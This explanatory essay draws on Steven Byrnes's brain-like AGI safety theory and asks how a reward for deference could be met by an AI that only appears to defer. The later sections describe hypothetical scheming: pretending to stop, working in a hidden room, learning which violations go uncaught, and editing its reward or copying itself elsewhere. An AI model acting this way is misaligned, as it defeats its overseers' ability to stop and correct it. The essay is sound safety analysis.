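# How a brain-like AGI could satisfy a built-in deference reward without deferring

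## The brain-like design and the place of a deference drive

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could invent technologies and run long projects on its own, using learning methods similar to those of the human brain. Its programmers would write the learning algorithms and a reward function, which is fixed code that scores what happens. The system would learn its knowledge and goals from experience.

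Suppose a programmer wants such a system to stop when she tells it to. She means that it should drop what it is doing, even if the job is nearly finished, and stay stopped after she leaves the room. But her reward function can reward only what code can detect. Code can test whether a microphone picked up the word "stop", whether the motors went still within two seconds, and whether a camera finds a smile on the face in front of it. She knows of no test for whether the system has accepted her decision, so she rewards still motors and a smile and hopes that acceptance will come with them. It might, but a good planner might also find other ways to get the smile.

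Much of the theory about cases like hers comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He began publishing a series of essays on brain-like AGI in 2022 and revised it heavily in January 2026.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. He says that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, which is mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It holds specific rules set by the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or producing hunger and making eating rewarding when short of food.

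Both subsystems need their own senses. A mouse bolts when a dark blob expands overhead, because the blob is often a bird. The genome cannot build that reflex on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from what the eyes see, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons, if any, will respond to expanding dark blobs. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, with a built-in test for these blobs.

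Steering works largely by sending reward. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery, and that squirrels end up burying nuts while people chase status partly because their rewards differ. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives a clearer example from software, AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It gets better and better at winning if it is rewarded for winning, and better and better at losing if the sign of the reward is flipped.

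In a brain-like AGI, the programmers play the role that the genome plays in an animal. The system learns its own world model, the network of concepts it uses to understand and predict things, while the programmers write the Steering Subsystem more or less by hand. Any general intelligence probably needs some of the drives they put there, such as curiosity early in training. Other drives might be copied from people, such as those behind love or guilt. The programmers can also add any other drive they like, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes puts "do whatever my human supervisor wants" in this last group and says that no one knows how to implement it. A deference drive would therefore be one more term in the reward function, a deference reward, alongside whatever terms the company added to make the system do useful work.

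### One decision, from plan to correction

Give the programmer's system a pair of robot arms and a tray of parts to sort. With ten parts to go, she says "stop".

The world model registers the word and who spoke it. The planner, which generates possible actions, proposes halting, and the world model predicts that the arms will go still, she will smile, and ten parts will stay unsorted. The value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring, then rates this thought. It is the closest thing in the design to what the agent wants. The planner may next propose sorting the last ten parts quickly and then halting, and the value function rates that thought too. Thoughts with poor ratings give way to others, while one with a good rating persists and moves the arms.

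Only now does the reward function have anything to score. It checks the microphone, the motors and the camera and returns a number, and a learning rule uses that number to correct the value function. Byrnes describes the rule, in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), as something like temporal-difference learning. The textbook form is short:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γ · V(s′) − V(s))

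Here s is the agent's situation, which in a brain-like system has to include the plan it has in mind, and V(s) is the value function's current estimate of that situation's value. The situation one step later is s′, its estimate is V(s′), and r is the reward that arrives in between. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The expression inside the outer parentheses is the prediction error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the value function had estimated. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each prediction error moves the estimate. The arrow means that the new value replaces the old one.

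Suppose the value function rates halting at 0.5, the reward is 1, no further reward follows, and α is 0.1. The error is 0.5, so the new rating is 0.55. After many repetitions, the rating approaches 1. Something similar seems to happen in brains. According to an essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this kind of error.

The reward enters the formula as a number, with no record of why the code issued it. The agent comes to value whatever its world model treats as the cause. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and is jumpy around Jessa from then on. Similarly, if the robot's world model attributes the reward to the programmer's smile, the robot will come to value smiles, and will value being stopped only as a means to them.

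The planner chooses by V because r does not exist until after the act. This delay is harmless for most mistakes, since the correction arrives in time for the next attempt. But the correction comes too late for plans that leave no next attempt, such as sending a copy of the agent to another machine or editing the reward function, as Byrnes observes in *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025).

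### Why code cannot refer to deference

A competent AGI will have read a great deal about people, so its world model will very likely contain something close to our concept of deference. It would be convenient to reward the system whenever it acts on that concept, instead of basing the reward on microphone and camera input.

The concept of deference is hard to locate in an AGI's world model. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) describes the human world model as a huge unlabeled data structure, probably many gigabytes in size. An AGI's would be similar, with no entry labeled "deference". Worse, the programmer writes the reward function before training starts, when the world model is still random and does not yet contain the concept.

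The symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the problem of how symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. A version of it arose in evolution. Byrnes imagines being stung when an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The genome cannot have wired his neurons for Rita or politics to the circuit that makes the remark sting, because he acquired those concepts during his lifetime.

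A learning algorithm could work out the connection if it had a correct signal to learn from, but something would have to compute that signal. The programmer has the same problem. She can train a classifier for deference on labeled examples, but to label them she needs a way to tell deference from its imitations, which is what she lacked to begin with. Byrnes admits that a reader could take the puzzle as a reason to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He thinks evolution solved the puzzle by starting with crude innate detectors, such as ones for faces and voices, and training predictors on their output.

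Unlike evolution, programmers can open up the trained system and look for the concept. Byrnes supports such research but warns against relying on it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) he points out that a world model might have millions of entries, some of them hard to put into words, and that a brain-like AGI would go on changing them as it ran. A company that kept pausing its system to check would lose ground to one that did not.

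Finding the concept once would not be enough either. Suppose the programmer succeeds in attaching value to "do what she wants" when the system models her as a single rational agent with one set of wishes. Later it learns that her wishes contradict one another and vary with the occasion, and that she is made of neurons. It is then unclear what the old goal refers to. Byrnes calls this an ontological crisis, and it could happen after years without a failure.

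### What counts as deference

Deference here means really accepting correction, instruction and shutdown from the people in charge, whether or not they are watching. Three other things look much like it.

A system can obey every instruction without deferring to the person who gives them. Suppose it talks to its programmer each morning and persuades her to want what it already wanted, so that she never gives an order that conflicts with its plans. If it manipulated her, it has not deferred, but if it gave her honest advice that she was free to reject, it seems to have. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that it is very hard to draw this line on principle, because human goals are themselves unsettled and open to influence. The same difficulty applies to deference, and a more careful definition would not remove it.

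A submission display is a signal, such as a bowed head or, in a chatbot, a prompt apology. A system can defer without giving one. For example, it might tell the programmer twice, flatly, that she is making a mistake, then halt and not resist whatever she does next. A reward function based on displays would score this system below a fawning one that halts only while she is in the room.

Approval-seeking, or wanting people to think well of you, can conflict with deference. Suppose the programmer says "stop" and goes home, and the system correctly predicts that she would be delighted to find the parts sorted in the morning. A system that wants her approval has a reason to sort them, while a deferential system would leave them alone. Byrnes calls the human drive that makes it rewarding when someone feels good thinking about you Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse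 seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that this drive also leads people to take pride in following norms when nobody is around. Someone who would stop out of that sort of pride, even when alone, does seem to defer. This drive may well be the source of much human deference.

The established term in AI safety is corrigibility. *The technical alignment problem* broadly defines a corrigible AGI as one that wants people to remain able to turn it off, to know the true situation, and to be in control. This requires a little more than deference, since a system could accept every correction and never volunteer the fact that would have prompted one. The researcher Paul Christiano uses the word somewhat differently, for an AI that tries at each moment to do what its supervisor wants it to be trying to do.

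Deference has to be designed in, because ordinary goals work against it. An AGI whose only goal is to cure cancer has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't work on a cure while it is off. The same holds for nearly any goal about the distant future, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Byrnes suggests adding a different type of preference, one about the whole course of events, such as "the humans will remain in control." A deference drive should produce this preference rather than "the humans will ultimately wind up in control," which is only about the final outcome. An AGI could satisfy the latter by taking control now and handing it back much later.

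Byrnes now favors corrigibility less as a target than he once did. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he judges it worse and harder to aim for than an AGI that enjoys finding out the truth and telling people about it. He expects a system motivated by immediate human approval to become sycophantic, and one motivated by eventual approval to brainwash people. He considers pride in being helpful only slightly better, since most people do not find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. These objections apply to producing deference through approval and do not settle whether some other reward could produce it.

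### Goodhart's law and two ways to miss

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that had a limited supply of leather and received a bonus for the number of shoes it made, so it produced huge quantities of tiny children's shoes. An AI program that learned to play Tetris paused the game to survive forever. Engineers want solutions they would not have thought of, and Byrnes sees no principled difference between those and loopholes, because both meet the specification in an unexpected way.

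In the brain-like design, a measure can stop matching what it was meant to measure when the programmer turns her intention into reward code, and again when training turns the reward into a value function.

When the first translation fails, the result is specification gaming, also called outer misalignment, in which the reward function rewards something the programmer did not want. Her robot stops moving its arms when it hears "stop", gets the smile, and goes on sorting with a second pair of arms in the next room. The code returns a full score, so the update rule correctly raises the value of doing this again.

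Failure in the second translation is called goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. It can happen even if the reward code is faultless. Suppose the code catches every failure to halt, but in training the order always came from the same programmer, so the value function learned "stop for her". When a colleague with equal authority says "stop", the arms keep moving. The reward code will score this badly, but only afterward. The planner chose the action using only the value function, which had not been trained on orders from anyone else.

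Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of misgeneralization are human. In *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but the person refuses because the value function rates the plan of taking it as bad. Some people also take naltrexone, which blunts the effect of opioids, so in a sense they edit their own reward function. We approve because we are the agents, but a programmer would not approve if her AGI did the same to the deference reward she built into it.

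The training record often looks the same whether the outcome is good or bad. Code that penalizes a system only when it detects a lie is penalizing getting caught, even if its author meant to penalize lying itself. Similarly, a reward meant for stopping may in practice reward being seen to stop. This ambiguity is the root of Byrnes's worry that rewards for outward behavior teach an AI to scheme.

The programmer also cannot aim for a value function that predicts reward as accurately as possible. A perfectly accurate one would give a very high rating to the plan of breaking into the reward function and setting its output to the maximum. Byrnes instead calls an update good when it brings the value function closer to what the designer intended. That seems like the right standard, but the update formula uses r, not the designer's intention.

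An AGI clever enough to do all this would know what the programmer meant, but knowing would not make it care. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander. Aliens arrive, prove that they created us, and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them perfectly and still refuse the correction. The programmer could try to reward "adopting what I mean", but she would have to write that reward in code too, and would face the same problem.

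Today's chatbots seem to be a counterexample, since they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. Byrnes attributes this to their training on human text, which leads them to imitate people who already behave that way, and he denies that their behavior is evidence about a system whose abilities come from reward. One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that the two cases differ so much, arguing that reinforcement learning is also a large part of how language models are aligned and plays a growing part in their training, so questions about what a reward teaches apply to them too.

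### Who wants to design such drives

Byrnes wants "reward function design" to become a research field, partly because he thinks the subject gets too little attention. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He also finds that hardly anyone in the neuroscience that borders on AI studies the brain's reward function. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver, expect AGI to come from reward-driven agents or something close to them, and have published ideas about what should motivate such agents. Byrnes gives them credit for addressing the question but considers their ideas cursory and flawed.

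His grounds for hope are that the human reward function leads to compassion and norm-following at least some of the time, so reward functions that do this evidently exist. It is less clear how much this helps an engineer, because an AGI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other children. A reward-driven AGI would also have no social drives unless its programmers wrote them in, which they would not currently know how to do.

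The design is also a forecast of what AGI will be like. Byrnes does not expect large language models to become AGI, and many AI researchers disagree with him. The essay in Asterisk, which is sympathetic to his theory, concedes that if those researchers are right, his model of the brain offers little insight into AI safety.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that they would probably reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch, and so would people who think evolution "pretrained" it. He counts many modelers in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, as agreeing with him. He also calls it controversial whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, though he thinks much of that dispute is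 about definitions. The brain doesn't do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms in current AI papers, but it does if the term covers anything that repeats what worked and avoids what hurt.

In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for a large stock of hardwired rules. This fits his picture but does not settle the argument, because it does not show that the cortex starts out blank.

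The programmer faces the grounding problem whichever side of this dispute is right. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, human brains may avoid the problem by having some social concepts built in, which would make people a poorer guide to how a learned concept can acquire a reward. But her machine would still learn all of its concepts from a random start, because she built it that way, and she would still have written its reward function before any of them existed.

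## What hardwired detectors can sense, and how learned predictors extend them

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised 2026), Byrnes sketches how the brain might solve its grounding problem, which is getting from raw sights and sounds to something like "this person approves of me". A programmer could try to build a deference reward from the same parts.

### Detectors for faces, voices and eye contact

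An innate detector is a fixed test on sensory input. Byrnes describes a brainstem detector for venomous spiders that responds to simple patterns of blobs and movement. It also responds to centipedes, misses a spider that looks odd and sits still, and doesn't improve as the person learns about spiders.

Nearly all animals behave differently toward their own kind when they mate, fight or raise young, so Byrnes is confident that they have detectors for their own kind too. In people, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and a human way of walking. He thinks there is also a detector for eye contact. Noticing that something is looking at you would have been useful long before people existed, since a hiding mouse needs to run when a fox turns toward it.

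On Byrnes's account, all these detectors trigger a single hardwired response. He first called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species), then renamed it the social attention reflex in April 2026. It is quick and involuntary, like a startle. Byrnes guesses that its neurons are in the hypothalamus. To locate them, he suggests finding a face detector and tracing where its signals go.

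The behavioral evidence for innate face detection is good. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, review experiments in which newborn babies, some only minutes old, prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show a similar preference. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also recorded from the brains of young chicks with no experience of faces and found neurons that responded strongly to the face-like pattern and much less to an upside-down or asymmetric one, which is hard to explain by learning. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* suggests that the babies' preference reflects pressure to notice the shading of a face that is looking at the viewer. Newborns also pick out social things by their movement, according to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*,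 though researchers still dispute where that sensitivity comes from.

It is less clear that the face detector works the way Byrnes's division of the brain implies. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, recorded from a visual area in the midbrain of two macaques. They showed the monkeys 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, and matched the categories for contrast, size and coarseness of detail so that a preference for, say, high contrast could not be mistaken for a preference for faces. About half of the 222 neurons distinguished between categories 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and almost all of those preferred faces. A classifier using the neurons' firing at that moment could tell faces from other things with 80 percent accuracy. Face-selective areas in the temporal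 cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds.

This fits the sketch well, but the fast response to faces in these adult monkeys depended on early visual cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. When Yu and colleagues temporarily shut down the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the midbrain neurons almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind, even though they also receive a direct connection from the retina.

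This counts against the idea that the Steering Subsystem recognizes faces with its own senses, but may not rule it out. Yu and colleagues also built a model of the first stage of visual cortex from simple filters that respond to edges and stripes, and it separated faces from other objects about as well as the early midbrain response did. A crude face detector can therefore work without a learned concept of a face, as long as it combines the filters with the right weights. An experiment on adults cannot show whether those weights come from genes or experience.

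Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces have not settled the question either. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey* cites work in which such monkeys still reacted more strongly to faces than to other objects. Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe another experiment in which the monkeys showed no interest in faces, but suggest that the long deprivation may itself have made them develop abnormally.

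The programmer can leave this dispute to biologists, because she can buy a face detector. But the biology does suggest that such a detector may need very little information. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) compared photographs, drawings and simple patterns, and found that the fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Blurring the images made no difference. A detector that responds to such a simple pattern will also respond to a doll's face.

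### How a predictor extends a detector

A face detector works only when there is something like a face to see, but people also react to someone they are merely thinking about. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors. A short-term predictor takes in the agent's current thoughts, which he calls the context, and its output is a prediction of some hardwired reaction. The reaction that actually occurs is the supervisor, and it corrects the prediction. In its simplest form, the arithmetic is:

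p = w · c

w ← w + η · g · (s − p) · c

Here c lists how active each concept is, and w lists each concept's weight. The prediction, p, is the sum of each concept's activity times its weight. The supervisor is s, and η is the learning rate. The gate, g, is 1 when the predictor is allowed to learn and 0 when it is not.

Suppose a spider jumps out of an exercise bike in a dark basement. Four concepts (spider, bike, basement and darkness) are active at strength 1, the weights start at 0, the reaction has strength 1, and η is 0.1. Each weight then rises to 0.1. The predicted reaction is now 0.4 for the whole scene and 0.1 for a different exercise bike in a bright gym.

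A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that finding one spider on an exercise bike does not make anyone afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes answered that it does, but usually too weakly to notice. He said the fear would become obvious after spiders on five bikes in five places, and would fade after a run of bikes without spiders.

The prediction can also trigger the reaction. If someone tells you there is a spider behind you, you become jittery even though no detector has fired. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode and likens it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A wrong prediction could keep confirming itself, so the hardwired circuitry must be able to override the predictor.

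Byrnes gives an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, without insisting that children really work this way. A small child sees an unfamiliar adult, and a hardwired rule produces fear. That fear trains a predictor, so the child is afraid as soon as the adult visits again. This time the adult stays and plays. After a while without harm, the hardwired circuitry ends the fear. This also trains the predictor, so the child is relaxed on the third visit.

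Sometimes it is better for a predictor to stop learning. Goslings imprint 13 to 16 hours after hatching and then follow whatever they imprinted on. Byrnes proposes that during those hours, a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor to recognize this particular mother, and that the predictor then permanently stops learning. Later sights cannot confuse the gosling about who its mother is, but a gosling that imprinted on a boot will keep following the boot. Byrnes considers this account plausible but says he has not read the imprinting literature closely enough to know whether it is right.

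### Reading a feeling in someone else

Knowing that a person is present isn't enough to know that she approves, so Byrnes adds control of attention to his account. Someone looking at a swamp can picture a dress instead, so her thoughts need not match what she sees. If a spider then moves at the edge of her vision, a reflex turns her head and her attention toward it, and her thoughts have to match what she sees. He thinks the Steering Subsystem can also direct attention toward or away from bodily sensations, as when an itch becomes impossible to ignore.

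This makes it possible to locate a feeling among the unlabeled concepts of the world model. Byrnes proposes a short-term predictor whose context consists of learned concepts of feelings, and whose gate opens only while a person is attending to her own body. At those times her concept of pleasure is active when she really is pleased, so the predictor can learn which concept goes with the hardwired pleasure signal. The gate has to be closed while she is absorbed in a novel, for example, or the predictor would learn from moments when the hero is in a rage and she is only mildly annoyed. Byrnes compares the predictor to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to find a concept inside an AI model.

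Now suppose she looks at a friend who is smiling. She has learned from her own case that smiles go with pleasure. The social attention reflex turns her attention to the friend and briefly away from her own body, so her concept of pleasure no longer has to match what she feels, and the smile can activate it. The predictor responds to the concept as usual, and because the reflex is active, hardwired circuitry can treat the result as information about somebody else. The shift of attention away from her own body also closes the gate, so the mismatch between her friend's pleasure and her own state does not teach the predictor to ignore smiles. The gate would be closed for the same reason during the novel, even with nobody else in the room.

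Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and doesn't involve trying to see things from the friend's point of view. It doesn't have to be kind, since envy and gloating also begin with noticing how someone feels.

Byrnes is fairly confident of this step, but less so than of the detectors and predictors. In reply to a commenter, he compared feelings to juggling, since we use the same concept for our own juggling and other people's. The commenter objected that thinking "she's happy" may resemble thinking "I'm happy" without resembling happiness itself. Byrnes answered that people reliably learn to recognize visual patterns they have never put into words, and could learn to link feelings with their outward signs in the same way. His answer is reasonable, but it does not show that the link is strong enough to provide a reliable signal.

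The same commenter suggested that people might have innate detectors for facial expressions, which would make the detour through one's own feelings unnecessary. Byrnes doubts this, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. Monkeys may still have a fast route for some expressions. In *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found one group of midbrain neurons with an early preference for threatening faces and another with a later preference for fearful ones. They report no group for pleased faces, and the preferences they found need not be innate.

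As Byrnes points out, his route can carry only feelings. Your Steering Subsystem has hardwired signals for pleasure, pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so it can do nothing with the thought that your friend is looking at one. By the same reasoning, a circuit copied from this one could register that the programmer seems pleased, but not that she is still in control.

### Why being looked at leads to wanting to be liked

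Byrnes turns the reading of someone's pleasure into a reward by adjusting it in two ways. A hardwired signal for friend or enemy sets its sign, and the agent's own arousal sets its size, since arousal jumps when an encounter feels important. A simple way to write this is:

R = A · F · P

P is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if she seems displeased. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and A is arousal. The formula produces compassion toward a friend by making her pleasure rewarding and her distress unpleasant, and it produces spite toward an enemy by doing the reverse.

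Nothing in the formula refers to what the other person is thinking about, so the formula alone doesn't explain why anyone would want to be liked. Byrnes explains it by timing. When a friend walks up, looks at you and says "hey", her eyes and voice set off your detectors, and the circuit reads her feelings while she is thinking about you. If most of the readings in your life happen at such moments, most of the reward comes when people are pleased with you. The value function then learns to favor being liked, which is Byrnes's account of Approval Reward. *Social drives 2* (2025) attributes both the wish to help and the habit of sugar-coating bad news to this reward. Learned predictors extend it to absent people, so even imagining a friend's approval is faintly rewarding, which Byrnes connects with pride.

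If this is right, the balance between wanting to be liked and caring about others should depend on what sets off a person's detectors. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact should care a lot about being liked and less about how other people feel. Byrnes suggests that the reverse holds for many autistic people, who may readily notice distant voices and avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them. This is an attempt at an explanation, and he has not tested it.

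He also used to think that people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from those who make an encounter feel important, whether they admire them or not. For example, his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a visiting four-year-old idolized him.

Byrnes describes these circuits as much more speculative than the parts they are built from. As far as he knows, nobody has found neurons for the friend-or-enemy signal. He cites experiments in which rats free a trapped companion only when they are friendly toward it, but notes that the rats might just find a happy squeak rewarding, which would not require them to read feelings.

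### A candidate deference reward

A programmer who wanted to adapt this design might reward her robot when a person is present, the person seems pleased, and the robot has just yielded. The following rule is a simplified illustration and not a proposal of Byrnes's:

```
person_present = face_detector(camera) or voice_detector(microphone)
seems_pleased  = pleasure_readout(world_model) if person_present else 0
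just_yielded   = heard_stop and motors_still_within_2_seconds
reward         = seems_pleased if just_yielded else 0
```

A readout is any device that detects whether a concept is active inside the agent. Here the readout is the predictor for pleasure, read while the robot attends to the person. A smile detector would be a simpler substitute. Both can produce false positives and false negatives.

| Input | What it senses | What it stands for | False positives | False negatives |
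|---|---|---|---|---|
| `person_present` | A face-like pattern or speech-like sound | Someone in charge is here | A recording, a doll, a visitor with no authority | A masked face, a supervisor who types her orders from another building |
| `seems_pleased` | The agent's concept of pleasure, active while it attends to her | She approves of its having stopped | She is pleased about a message on her phone, or smiles out of politeness | She is glad it stopped but too tired to show it |
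| `just_yielded` | The word "stop", then still motors | The agent has accepted her decision | The arms jam, or the agent waits for her to leave before carrying on | It takes five seconds to put down a heavy part safely |

Requiring all three conditions gives some protection against rewarding false deference. If each test wrongly passes one case in ten and the errors are independent, all three are wrong together only once in a thousand. But a single error is enough when the other two conditions really hold. If the programmer is in the room and delighted but the robot only appears to have yielded, the case still passes one time in ten. Requiring all three conditions also makes misses more common. If each test misses a tenth of the real cases, the rule fails to reward about 27 percent of real deference. These figures assume that errors are accidental, and a planner that learned to cause them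 would make them far more common.

The programmer could use Byrnes's point about timing to deal with the message on the phone. She could count her pleasure only in the second or two after the robot stops, and only while she is looking at it. The pleasure she counts would then more often be about the robot, though it might still be about how tidy the tray looks.

#### Who counts as a person

Even a perfect face detector would not pick out the right people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI with humanlike social drives could be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human detectors settle the easy cases, such as family members and bacteria, but culture and motivation have a large influence on the cases in between. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may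 start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because her friends do. People also sometimes stop empathizing with a person because it feels better not to.

For a deference reward, the corresponding mistakes would be ignoring a real supervisor and taking orders from a puppet. An engineer has an advantage over evolution because she can train a video classifier to recognize particular people, and so choose whose approval counts. But if the classifier recognizes only her face, the robot gets no reward for stopping when her successor tells it to. Byrnes would also tune the detectors to people and not to animals, and rely on people's own wish to see animals treated well.

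#### Whether animal submission offers a better signal

Motionless motors are a poor sign of acceptance, but many animals behave in ways that look closer to it. For example, a rat that loses a fight may roll onto its back. If a hardwired brain state underlies such behavior, perhaps a programmer could build a similar state into her system and reward the system for being in it.

The state does seem to exist, and two crude cues in the right order can trigger it. In *Losing without Fighting*, Rillich and Stevenson (2017) stroked an aggressive male cricket's antenna with the antenna of another male, then gave it two light puffs of air on the cerci, the sensory organs at its rear. The cricket immediately became submissive and behaved as if it had lost a fight, though no opponent had beaten it. The puffs had no such effect without the stroke beforehand, or when the stroke came more than a minute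 earlier.

*Evidence of a Role for the Lateral Hypothalamic Area Juxtadorsomedial Region (LHAjd)* links the defensive behavior of defeated rats to part of the hypothalamus, as Byrnes's theory would predict. The rats also behave defensively later, when the attacker is gone and only the surroundings remind them of the fight. This would be expected if a short-term predictor had learned from the original reaction, but other kinds of learning could also explain it.

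Neither finding makes submission a good substitute for deference. Submission is a response to threat or defeat, and a defeated animal may challenge the winner again once it has a better chance. Byrnes's sketch also includes a drive to receive submission from others, which the programmer would have to leave out because it would reward the agent for dominating people.

### Three ways to ground the concepts

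In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes compares three ways to give an AGI labeled concepts of human feelings.

One approach is to copy the biology by giving the AGI humanlike emotions. Predictors would use its emotional signals as labels to find the matching concepts while it attended to them, so nobody would have to examine millions of concepts by hand. However, the AGI may need emotions its designers would prefer to omit. Byrnes would like to leave out spite, for instance, but suspects that omitting any major emotion could interfere with the AGI's ability to read people's feelings. He considers including such emotions at very low levels, or only during training.

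Programmers could also use interpretability. The AGI would watch many videos of people and form concepts of emotion because they help predict what people do, and the programmers would then find and label those concepts. An AGI grounded this way might not need to feel anything. Byrnes tentatively leans toward this option but sees a dilemma. If the programmers keep correcting the labels with new data, Goodhart's law eventually applies, because new technology creates situations where the data no longer reflect what the programmers meant. If they stop, the old labels can lose their meaning in an ontological crisis. Unlike the gosling's predictor, which was stuck with whatever it had learned on the first day, a frozen label in an AGI could start out right and become wrong. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept, but if he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating the labels, as people do.

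The remaining option is to build the concepts by hand, as many evolutionary psychologists believe the genome does. Byrnes suspects that this is incoherent. Listing emotions is easy, but connecting each one to the faces, voices and situations that go with it is hard, and those connections have to be learned.

All three approaches would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which does not exist. Labels are also useless unless the AGI applies the concepts when it deals with people. Byrnes sees no way to make it do so other than the biological method, in which detectors direct attention to a person and their feelings. He would probably also make paying attention to people rewarding in itself.

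These options were designed for feelings, and deference is not a feeling. The biological method can find the concept of pleasure because the agent has a hardwired pleasure signal to train on. To find the concept of deference this way, the agent would need a hardwired signal that was active exactly when it accepted a correction. The nearest thing in nature is a state that two puffs of air can produce in a cricket. So copying the brain might give the programmer a reasonable version of `seems_pleased`, but for `just_yielded` she would have to find the concept by inspecting the trained system or settle for detecting that the motors are still.

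## How a planner learns to trigger the detectors without deferring

Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, and under the programmer's rule a plan that fools the sensors earns as much as a real stop.

Byrnes builds a general argument on this. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Almost every reward function in the technical literature fits that description, and so does the programmer's rule if it uses a smile detector. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that any such reward will eventually lead a powerful brain-like AGI to scheme, meaning that it acts docile while looking for chances to escape control or do something equally bad. It counts as scheming even if no chance ever comes. For a deference reward, the argument runs as follows:

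1. The reward depends on signals, such as still motors and a smile, and some plans produce those signals without deference.
2. Training makes the value function an ever closer match to the reward.
3. The planner searches widely enough to find such plans.
4. So the value function comes to rate them as highly as deferring, and the planner chooses one whenever it has something to gain.

The condition at the end matters because a robot rewarded only for deference would have no reason to prefer pretending to stop over stopping. But the programmer built this robot to sort parts, so it also gets a reward for sorted parts, and it loses that reward if it stops.

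### Whether some false deference always gets through

Byrnes thinks a small gap in detection is enough for a robot to learn the wrong motivation. The robot can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and its programmer will miss some of the violations, especially the borderline ones. The reward then supports "follow the rule unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rule", so he expects the robot to end up motivated by the version with the exception.

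One answer is to improve detection as the agent improves. Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained." Byrnes takes this to mean using AI assistants to catch sneaky behavior. He grants that these assistants might keep an agent from going far wrong, but they will not be perfect and may be scheming too.

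Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent cannot exploit them systematically. He accused Byrnes of treating the hostile AI as flawless while assuming that every helpful one has weaknesses. To deal with scheming assistants, he suggested starting with a trustworthy human and using each trusted assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid reply to what he had written and rewrote the passage, though he rejects the idea for other reasons.

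The argument holds only if the misses follow a pattern. If the programmer catches nine fakes in ten and the robot can't predict which one she will miss, it will learn that pretending isn't worthwhile. But if she never checks the next room, it can learn when pretending is safe. Byrnes expects a capable agent to find such patterns. In his *Self-dialogue* (2025), where he argues as both an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist predicts that an agent whose rewards depend on whether it gets caught will build a very detailed model of what gets caught.

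### How value moves from stopping to seeming to stop

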